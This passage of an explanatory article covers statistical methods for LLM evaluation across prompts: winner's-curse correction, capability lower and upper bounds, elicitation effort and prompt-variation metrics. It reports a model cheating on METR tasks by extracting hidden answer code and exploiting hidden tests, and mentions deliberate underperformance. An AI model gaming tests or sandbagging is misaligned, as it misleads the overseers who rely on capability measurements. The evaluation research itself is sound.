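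1. A search program tries prompts on its own tuning items and keeps a shortlist, which then stays fixed.
2. Every prompt on the shortlist answers every item in a separate pool.
3. The evaluator randomly divides the pool into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. The scoring half determines a weight for each prompt, with higher-scoring prompts getting more weight.
5. The evaluator multiplies each prompt's score on the held-out half by its weight and adds the results.
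6. The evaluator repeats steps 3 to 5, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.
7. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator randomly changes how much each item counts and measures how far the estimate moves, including the effect of each item on the weights.

The weights come from the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, with each prompt's score on the scoring half replacing a token's score and a setting τ replacing temperature. Zhang and colleagues use weights instead of picking the top prompt because the top prompt can change from split to split when two prompts are close, and the usual intervals don't account for this. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked the top prompt, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time when it used weights.

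SIREN corrects for luck when all prompts are equally good. In a simulation with 50 such prompts and 500 items, the best observed score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 49% of the time, compared with about 94% for SIREN's intervals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on real models, using the mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran two kinds of prompt search, random search and a program called DSPy, on each of eleven open models with four budgets. The table compares the best observed score and SIREN's estimate with a reference value they calculated from many more random splits. It also shows how often the best observed score and SIREN's estimate each correctly indicated whether the tuned prompts beat the default prompt, out of 44 cases per row.

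| Questions and search | Best score minus reference | SIREN minus reference | Best score right | SIREN right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 | 21 | 42 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 | 33 | 43 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 | 15 | 42 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 | 40 | 40 |

Most of the difference in the first column comes from the choice of reference, not from the winner's curse. The reference is the expected result of SIREN's weighting, and with τ = 1, the value in these experiments, the weights are nearly equal. For example, three prompts that score 50%, 30% and 20% get weights of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Their combined score is 35%, close to the plain average of 33%. With τ = 0.05, the best prompt gets a weight of 0.98 and the combined score is almost 50%.

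SIREN's estimate on MMLU-Pro is therefore close to the average over the shortlist, and the best score should be higher even without luck. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the best prompt scored 32.4% and SIREN's estimate was 21.3%. Zhang and colleagues also picked the top prompt on one half of the items and scored it on the other half. Those scores averaged 32.3% over ten repeats, so the 11-point gap can't be mainly luck. The shortlist must have contained some poor prompts that nobody would choose.

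In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with its own target, which for the best score is the true rate of the winning prompt. Over all 176 cases, the best score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and both methods were right about the default prompt 165 times. The formula predicts a small winner's curse here because the test sets were large (the law pool, for example, had about 1,000 questions) and every prompt answered the same questions. The MMLU-Pro results are therefore good evidence that the average prompt on a shortlist is worse than the best one, but little evidence that tuned scores on large test sets are badly inflated.

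An evaluator who will use only the winning prompt should choose a small τ, or pick the top prompt in each split and accept less reliable intervals when prompts have close scores. SIREN's interval is also calculated for a fixed shortlist, so it doesn't account for the different prompts that another run of the search might have produced. Measuring that variation requires repeating the whole search, which Zhang and colleagues did 20 times for Qwen3-8B on the law questions. The resulting prompts averaged 32.4% on unseen questions, and SIREN's average estimate was 32.7%.

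## When is a score from a few prompts a lower bound on capability?

Once an evaluator has a fair score for one prompt, it supports a claim about the model that reaches beyond that prompt. If GPT-4 passes as human in half of its games with some persona, then passing in half of its games is something GPT-4 can do, and its best score over all allowed prompts must be at least that high. In symbols, for every prompt p in the allowed set P,

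$$\max_{q \in P} S(m, q, s) \ge S(m, p, s)$$

A low score from one prompt does not show that a model lacks a capability, because another prompt may work better. If a prompt scores 6%, the best score across all prompts is at least 6% and may be far higher.

Jones and Bergen think their public Turing test understates GPT-4's ability because "it seems very likely that much more effective prompts exist." They also warn that the same results may overstate it, because unpaid judges may not have tried very hard. Both warnings can be right, since the first is about prompts they didn't try and the second is about whether the Dragon prompt's 49.7% is a fair score. If that score is fair, it is a lower bound on GPT-4's ability even if better prompts exist.

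### Putting a number on the bound

An observed score can be above the true rate by luck, so the bound has to sit somewhat below it. For an observed score ŝ on n items or games, the usual one-sided limit is

$$L = \hat{s} - z\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})/n}$$

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Dragon's 49.7% of 855 games gives a limit of about 47%.

That would be the right figure if Jones and Bergen had tested only Dragon. They tested 45 machine witnesses, and each witness's limit has a 5% chance of being higher than its true rate. Over 45 independent witnesses, the chance that at least one limit is too high is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%, and the top scorer's limit is a likely candidate. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% among the 45 witnesses. Each gets 0.11%, which raises z to 3.06 and lowers Dragon's limit to about 44.5%.

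| Witness | Observed success rate | 95% limit | Limit corrected for the number of witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra, first version of the paper | 41% of 79 games | 32% | 25% (25 witnesses) |
| Dragon, final version | 49.7% of 855 games | 47% | 44.5% (45 witnesses) |

The bound for GPT-4 rose by almost 20 percentage points between the two versions, mostly because Dragon played many more games. The two bounds are consistent, since a model that can reach 44.5% can also reach 25%. A bound can also be correct but too low to be useful. For example, India's one success in 18 games shows, at 95% confidence, that GPT-4 can pass at least 0.3% of the time.

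These limits are approximate. The formula assumes that the number of games was fixed in advance, but the software gave more games to witnesses that were winning. It also assumes that the games were independent, which is nearly true for Dragon because most of its games were against first-time judges. The later preregistered experiment had neither problem, and it needs no correction for 45 witnesses because Jones and Bergen had already chosen the prompt. GPT-4 passed in 54% of those games, and the lower end of the interval was 44%, almost the same bound.

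### When the bound fails

Many errors that make a score a poor estimate of capability still leave it a valid lower bound. When a scoring program can't parse Phi-4's JSON and gives it 0.7%, the model can still do at least that well. The bound is wrong only when something other than the ability being measured raises the score.

Luck in a prompt search is one such cause. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of 50 equally good prompts, the true rate was 59.6%, but the best observed score on 500 items averaged about 63.6%. The uncorrected lower confidence limit for a score of 63.6% is 60.1%, which is above the true rate. Correcting for 50 prompts lowers the limit to 57%. Scoring the best-scoring prompt again on held-out items also works, and it is simpler when a search program keeps writing new prompts and the number of comparisons to correct for is unknown.

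Held-out items don't help if the model saw the answers in training. The nonprofit evaluator METR lists some signs of this in its guidelines for elicitation (work done after training, such as prompting or adding tools, to bring out what a model can do). One sign is that the model quotes a long stretch of a published solution word for word. Another is that it writes a finished program in one go when the task normally takes rounds of debugging. A prompt can also leak answers if its solved examples overlap with the test or if its author wrote the hints after reading the test items.

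Newer models sometimes cheat by finding a task's hidden answers or tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

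METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. The result depended almost entirely on what to do with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
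| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The first is the natural basis for a lower bound because it counts cheating attempts as failures. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can only make the figure too low. The bottom of that interval is 5 hours. This bound still assumes that METR caught nearly all the cheating.

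METR also believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. If so, a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt could choose one that encourages cheating.

A scoring rule can overstate capability even without any cheating. Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so a score of 25% isn't a lower bound on knowledge. GPT-4's 97.6% on the test that contained only prime numbers wasn't a lower bound on its ability to recognize primes either, because always answering "prime" would have scored 100%.

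### Could careless judges explain Dragon's score?

In a Turing test, the judges determine the score. Some of the unpaid participants in Jones and Bergen's experiment pretended to be an AI for fun when they were the witness, and some judges cited such behavior as a reason for calling a witness human.

ELIZA's results limit how much of Dragon's success could come from inattention. Suppose a share c of judges call every witness human without paying attention, and the rest are fooled at a rate t. The observed success rate is then r = c + (1 − c)t, so

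$$t = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

ELIZA passed in 22% of its games, so c can't be much above 22% if both witnesses faced the same mix of judges. Putting c = 0.22 and r = 0.497 into the formula gives 36%, so Dragon would still have fooled about a third of the attentive judges, before allowing for sampling error. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that ELIZA never fooled an attentive judge, whereas some judges reported that ELIZA seemed too bad to be a current AI. If the careless judges guessed at random instead, Dragon's pass rate among the attentive judges would still be about 50%.

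The 44.5% bound applies to five-minute chats in which volunteers from social media judged one witness. Judges who knew something about language models were more accurate, so a panel of specialists might identify Dragon as an AI more often. Changing the judges can affect the score as much as changing the prompt, as it did for LLaMa in the three-party game.

The lower bound guarantees only that at least one prompt scores that high. It also doesn't estimate what an ordinary user would get. Someone who asked GPT-4 to act human in their own words might score much lower, doing no better than the India prompt (6%) or the Victor prompt (17%).

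### Why an upper limit is harder

An evaluator has to rule out every allowed prompt to show that a model can't exceed some score. If the model fails all 100 independent test items with one prompt, its true success rate with that prompt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, with 95% confidence, but it could still succeed with another prompt.

Even after dozens of prompts fail, many working prompts may remain untested. Suppose an evaluator draws 45 prompts at random from a pool of 10,000, tests each one well enough to know whether it works, and finds that none do. The same formula with 45 in place of 100 shows that fewer than 6.4% of the pool work. The pool could still contain over 600 working prompts, and a determined user needs only one. A good prompt engineer or attacker would find a working prompt faster than this calculation suggests, because neither searches at random.

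A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case even a thorough search could miss what it can do.

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as agents, with a program called a scaffold that let them use tools and work through a task in many steps. They did no better than the best public model METR had tested. But METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities in the time it had, because a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

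### Which failures count?

METR's guidelines try to make failures more informative by sorting them according to how easily someone could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Definition | Example | What to do on the final test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the run as a success |
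| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | Easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it beforehand and accept what remains |

The evaluator first works on separate practice tasks and needs to fix all the spurious failures found there. The evaluator also needs to fix all the other major kinds of failure or, if new kinds keep appearing, the five most important causes. The evaluator runs the final test only after making these fixes, and an outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check how the failures were sorted.

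A refusal counts as a spurious failure because a small amount of further training could probably remove it. An evaluator who counts it as a real failure is measuring the model's willingness to do the task, which someone who stole the weights could change. METR gives some tests for telling spurious failures from real ones. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model keeps assuming that a human will finish the job.

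Sorting the failures involves judgment, and METR calls its recommendations informed guesses. When it wrote them, it hadn't run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

Counting spurious failures as successes turns a score that can support a lower bound into an attempt at an upper limit. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 succeed, 25 fail for spurious reasons and 35 fail for real ones. The model's demonstrated success rate is 40%, which can support a lower bound. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 65%, but no configuration has reached that score, and some of those 25 runs would probably have hit a real obstacle later. Treating 65% as an upper limit also assumes that the 35 real failures would still fail after more work. Fixing the cause of the spurious failures and rerunning the tasks is slower, but it shows how many of them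 the model can complete.

### How much has elicitation added?

The margin between a measured score and an upper limit on capability should depend on how much further work could raise the score. METR (2024) measured such gains on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small website and answering science questions with web access.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
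| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, before OpenAI's further training | Simple | 5% |
| June 2023 release | Simple | 30% |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and a second model that picks the best of eight possible actions at each step | 38% |

OpenAI's further training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the most advanced scaffold. METR's own work added 8 more points, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. METR takes this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent tasks.

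The evidence is thin. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice the measured gain. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that substantial room for improvement remained. The 26-point figure may be too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold can lower a score.

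METR (2026) also found little gain from changing the scaffold. It compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the data and Codex did in 14.5%, so neither tool was significantly better or worse. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the result.

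Some of the failures in that comparison would count as spurious under METR's own guidelines. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work if the user wanted, although there was no user. According to the comparison, extra prompting against giving up early could bring a moderate improvement. The test therefore shows that these two tools, used with few changes, didn't beat METR's scaffolds, but it doesn't rule out that another scaffold could.

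Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gives the largest estimate. It reports that some enhancements made after training improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites gains of this size as a reason to take elicitation seriously.

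That range is hard to compare with METR's 8 points, because the same amount of extra compute can add many points on one benchmark and very few on another. The range also describes some enhancements, not a typical one. A developer that has already applied the best of them can't expect the same gain again.

### How much effort is enough?

Nobody can try everything, so an upper limit on capability has to be stated for a given amount of effort. Google DeepMind's standard is to match the effort a motivated actor would make. The AI Security Institute similarly adjusts its experiments to different kinds of malicious user, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The same model would have a different upper limit for an amateur with a chatbot than for a well-funded team with its own servers.

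Under METR's 2024 protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, evaluators consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically. METR suggests checking such declarations afterwards by having a second team try to improve the score.

The protocol puts the burden of proof on whoever says a model is safe. If the 95% interval includes the danger threshold, the evaluator should either treat the model as above the threshold or keep running the tasks until the whole interval is below it, with a correction for having looked at the results along the way. The interval covers only the randomness of the runs, so the protocol also calls for a margin for elicitation that hasn't happened yet.

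None of these standards specifies when to stop testing. After a release, thousands of people may spend months on a model that evaluators had for weeks, and they can share what works. If the weights are public or stolen, people can keep trying indefinitely and can also train the model further. One way to compensate is to give evaluators access that ordinary users don't have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. This access makes an estimated upper limit on capability more credible for people who have only the public product, but it helps less if they have the weights.

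### Upper limits in practice

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, shows how much an actual upper limit depends on evidence from outside the test. The measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then checked for ways in which the figure might be much too low:

| Change to the evaluation | Time horizon |
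| --- | --- |
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Remove seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 h |

METR found the faulty tasks by reading through failed runs. It points out that checking only failures is biased, since this would miss faults that let a model pass.

METR also constructed a hypothetical agent by taking the best performer on each task from all the agents it had ever tested. This combined agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR calls that figure significantly biased upward because the method picks whichever agent was luckiest on each task, and used it only to check that the tasks could measure a much better model. The figure still isn't a strict upper limit, since an untried scaffold might solve a task that every agent had failed.

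The report was mainly about what OpenAI might build in the following six months. METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had an equally capable model in-house for some time, and took a projection near the top of the plausible range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own outside anyone's control.

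That conclusion assumes no sudden breakthrough. It also depends on OpenAI's statements that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance and that it knew of no evidence contradicting the results. METR didn't verify these statements, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

The next results don't settle whether the projection was good. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by METR's standard method was 11.3 hours, below the April limit, but the interval reached 40 hours and the other ways of counting gave far higher figures. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Setting an upper limit requires tasks that the model fails, and a model that solves nearly all the tasks fails too few. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead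 of other models.

Heavy elicitation can also mislead, because specialists who spend weeks on prompts and tools and repair failures along the way may get a score far above what most people get. METR has found that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Models that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. In early 2025, METR also found that experienced open-source programmers gained little or no productivity from using AI.

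METR treats this gap as a safety margin, reasoning that a benchmark score is a rough upper limit on what a model can do in the real world. That has been a fair reading of past models, but it could change as people learn to use agents better. Because of the same gap, a lower bound on a benchmark score isn't a lower bound on useful work.

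## How many prompts should be tested, and what should be reported?

The number of prompts to test and the way to summarize their scores depend on what the evaluator wants to know. One good prompt is enough to show that a model can reach a given score. Evaluators need more prompts to find out how well the model usually performs for users, or how often rewording a prompt without changing its meaning makes a correct answer wrong.

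### Matching the summary to the question

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the percentiles of its scores over many prompts. The median represents typical performance. The 95th percentile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could reach, and the 5th is what a product's users might get with no knowledge of prompting.

A low percentile is more useful than the lowest score, which tends to fall as an evaluator tries more prompts. Suppose a model's true scores over a large pool of prompts follow a normal curve with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest score will average about 54% with ten random prompts and about 50% with a hundred, so a more thorough test makes the same model look less dependable. The 5th percentile of the pool is about 53% however many prompts are tested. Ten prompts are too few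 to estimate it well, though, so an evaluator running a small test can only report the lowest score and the number of prompts tested.

A company that needs a dependable product should look at the low end of the score distribution. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon should look at the high end, because the model's best performance poses the greatest danger to the public.

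All these summaries describe a particular pool of prompts. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a pooled result means little unless the evaluator specifies which configurations it included and how often each was used. For example, an average over correctly spelled rewordings is a poor guide to how a model performs on hastily typed prompts.

### Estimating 100 scores from a few runs

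Running 100 prompts on every question costs 100 times as much as running one. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval, which runs each prompt on a few questions and predicts the rest. The prediction uses a formula from educational testing. Each prompt i gets a number θ_i for how well it works, each question j gets a number β_j for how hard it is, and the chance of a correct answer is

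$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A prompt with θ = 1 gives the model a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. The method has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of prompts and questions at random, but keep the number of tests per prompt and per question about equal.
2. Run those pairs and find the values of θ and β that fit the marks best.
3. For each prompt, average the real marks on the questions it was tried on and the predicted chances on all the others.
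4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the percentiles.

The simple alternative, averaging each prompt's real marks alone, fails when prompts have few marks each. With 200 answers and 100 prompts, each prompt gets two questions and can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. If the model's true rate is 70% with every prompt, about 9% of the prompts will score 0% and 49% will score 100%. The 5th percentile will appear to be 0% and the 95th 100%, although the prompts don't differ. PromptEval can allow for the difficulty of the questions each prompt got. Some versions also use the scores of similar prompts, judging similarity by prompt features such as colons and line breaks, or with an embedding model.

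PromptEval accurately estimated the percentiles of 15 open models' performance across 100 prompts on MMLU, using as many answers as two ordinary runs. Across three benchmarks, it needed the equivalent of two to four runs. The median, which measures typical performance, was usually accurate with only 200 answers, but the extreme percentiles, which measure dependability, took more.

The formula assumes that a better prompt raises the chance of success on every question. Real prompts often help on some questions and hurt on others, as with the GPQA Diamond verdicts that changed from prompt to prompt. The resulting prediction errors may largely cancel in a prompt's total score, but predictions for individual questions are less reliable. Maia Polo and colleagues also leave open how to choose the pool of prompts.

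Their MMLU data show that a claim about a model's knowledge of one subject, such as law or anatomy, needs more prompts than a claim about its overall score. Averaged over all 57 subjects, scores varied little between prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, most models' best and worst prompts were about 10 points apart on average, though some of that gap is chance because it compares the extremes of 100 prompts on about 250 questions.

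Results also depend on the prompt given to a model that grades answers. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge model 100 different grading prompts, and 36% of the prompts changed its ranking of four similar models.

### How many rewordings are enough?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a method for calculating how many rewordings to test. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable error (they suggest 1 percentage point) and how often the estimate may exceed it (they suggest 10% of the time). The evaluator then runs a cheap reference model on 100 random rewordings and treats the results as the truth. A program draws many smaller groups from the 100 and finds the smallest group size whose average and variance stay within the chosen error as often as required. The evaluator then tests every model in the comparison on that many rewordings.

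For the average alone, a standard formula gives a similar answer. If scores have a standard deviation σ across rewordings and the acceptable error is ε, the number needed for 90% confidence is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

| Standard deviation across rewordings | Rewordings for an error of 1 point | Rewordings for an error of 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 3 | 1 |
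| 2 points | 11 | 2 |
| 4 points | 44 | 5 |
| 7 points | 133 | 15 |

Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. The standard deviations ranged from under 1 point to about 7, a range the table covers, so no fixed number of prompts suits every case.

At the top of that range, their procedure underestimates how many rewordings are needed. It draws the smaller groups from the same 100 rewordings used to calculate the "true" average, so a group's average has to approach that value as the group grows. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the procedure would give a number below 60, but the actual error with that many rewordings would be about 1.5 points.

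Some of the spread in scores also came from sources other than wording. For SimpleQA, Lior and colleagues drew a new set of 1,000 questions for each rewording, which by itself moves a score near 40% by about 1.3 points. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at temperature 0, so GPT-4o's spread includes more run-to-run variation.

The reference model doesn't have to be strong. The small Llama-3.1-8B needed more rewordings than Llama-3.3-70B, so the number it needed was also enough for the larger model, though nobody knows if this holds across model families. Evaluators with less money can accept a larger error. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten versions of each of 222 questions.

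Another option is to keep adding prompts until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends this rule for repeated runs of one prompt, but it would also work for adding prompts.

For evaluators who must pick one prompt, Du and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the prompt's score minus a margin for error. This favors a prompt that reliably scores well over one that may have scored well by luck, and it helped most where the rankings were least stable.

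### Right under every wording, or under at least one

An average over prompts hides whether a model fails the same questions each time or different ones. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each question separately, defining its accessibility, A_q, as the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of one question.

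If someone asks a question in k randomly chosen wordings, the chance that at least one answer is right and the chance that all of them are right, averaged over the questions, are

$$\text{Access@}k = \text{E}_q[1-(1-A_q)^k] \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \text{E}_q[A_q^k]$$

Access@k is pass@k computed over k different wordings of a prompt instead of k attempts at the same wording. It suits people who can check the answers, while Reliable@k matters when nobody checks them.

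Suppose a test has two questions. Model 1 answers one question correctly in every wording and the other in none. Model 2 answers each question correctly in half the wordings.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility of the two questions | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Access@2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reliable@2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Access@5 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

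Although their averages don't distinguish the two models, a programmer with a good set of tests would prefer model 2, and a bank that sends answers straight to its customers would prefer model 1.

To measure accessibility on real benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from six of them. They dropped near-copies, then kept only wordings that two other OpenAI models and a program for detecting logical entailment accepted as equivalent. People who checked 1,072 pairs agreed with the filter on 97% to 98%. Each remaining question had at least five wordings and typically 7 to 10. Between 18 and 21 models answered each benchmark with greedy decoding. These are the median results over the models:

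| Benchmark | Right with the original wording | Right with every wording | Right with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |

A median model that scores 94% on GSM8K is right in every wording for only 78% of the questions. Testing more wordings could only lower the "every wording" column and raise the last column, so the true gaps are wider than those shown.

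Some of this variation might come from randomness in the model's answers rather than the wording. To check, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks and drew five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to two different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than two answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

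Making five attempts with five different wordings, instead of repeating one wording, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeating a single prompt therefore understates what a model can do and overstates how reliable it is for people who phrase things differently.

Two models with nearly the same average can also rank in opposite orders on Reliable@5 and Access@5. On MMLU, the average accessibilities of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. On the tool-calling benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5.

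Among 118 pairs of models with averages within 2 points of each other, the model with the higher Access@5 had the lower Reliable@5 in 53%. Much of this is arithmetic. For any model, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, the one that leads on Access@2 must trail on Reliable@2 by the same amount. Large reversals were uncommon. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and in 8 of those both gaps were statistically significant.

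Faghih and colleagues also compared models before and after 119 changes, such as a larger size or a switch to thinking mode. Thinking mode lowered the accuracy of six Qwen3 models on MMLU by 3.0 points on average, while the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points.

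Changes in results on individual questions are harder to interpret. Thinking mode changed the accessibility of 27% of the GSM8K questions, but running Qwen3-8B a second time with identical settings changed 11.6%. A good part of the change may therefore come from the small server differences that make outputs vary even at temperature 0.

An evaluator can test accessibility without running more prompts than usual by asking half of the questions in two wordings each. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this nearly always estimated the average, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points for every model. On TruthfulQA, which has 471 questions, it estimated Access@2 and Reliable@2 that precisely for only about half of the models.

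A language model instructed to stay fluent wrote all the wordings, and each counted equally. Real users may phrase prompts more strangely, and they use some phrasings much more often than others.

### Separating questions, prompts and chance

Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 questions. That score could describe the model's accuracy on these questions or on all questions like them, and the two have different margins of error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3).

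Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a mixed model, a regression that, like Miller's formula, treats the questions as a draw from a larger pool. For one language model and one prompt, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = a + u_j$$

where p_j is the chance of a correct answer to question j, a is the model's overall level and u_j is how much easier or harder than average the question is. The u_j follow a normal curve whose variance the regression estimates. Repeated trials of the same question show how much chance contributes, which is what lets the regression separate it from differences between questions.

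With n questions and R trials of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{Var}_j(p_j)}{n} + \frac{\text{E}_j[p_j(1-p_j)]}{nR}$$

Both terms contribute to the error in generalized accuracy, but only the second contributes to the error in benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in half of the 200 questions, and a 30% chance in the rest. With one trial per question, the standard error is 3.5 points for generalized accuracy and 2.7 for benchmark accuracy. Five trials lower these to 2.4 and 1.2 points. More trials can almost eliminate the error in benchmark accuracy, but the error in generalized accuracy can't fall below 2.1 points without more questions.

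Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 commercial language models on three benchmarks and got narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages give. The method requires extra assumptions, such as that question difficulty follows a normal curve. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, the language models averaged about 83% both on questions about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments are valid. Separating the sources of variation showed that the models answered each penguin question more consistently, but that the penguin questions varied more in difficulty.

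Prompts can enter the same regression as another random effect, with a further term for prompts that suit some questions better than others. If an evaluator runs K prompts on the same n questions, R times each, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{K} + \frac{V_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt×question}}}{nK} + \frac{V_{\text{chance}}}{nKR}$$

Take made-up but plausible values of 0.0016 (a standard deviation of 4 points between prompts), 0.09, 0.02 and 0.13. An evaluator who can afford 2,000 answers could spend them in these ways:

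| Prompts | Questions | Runs of each | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 4.4 points |

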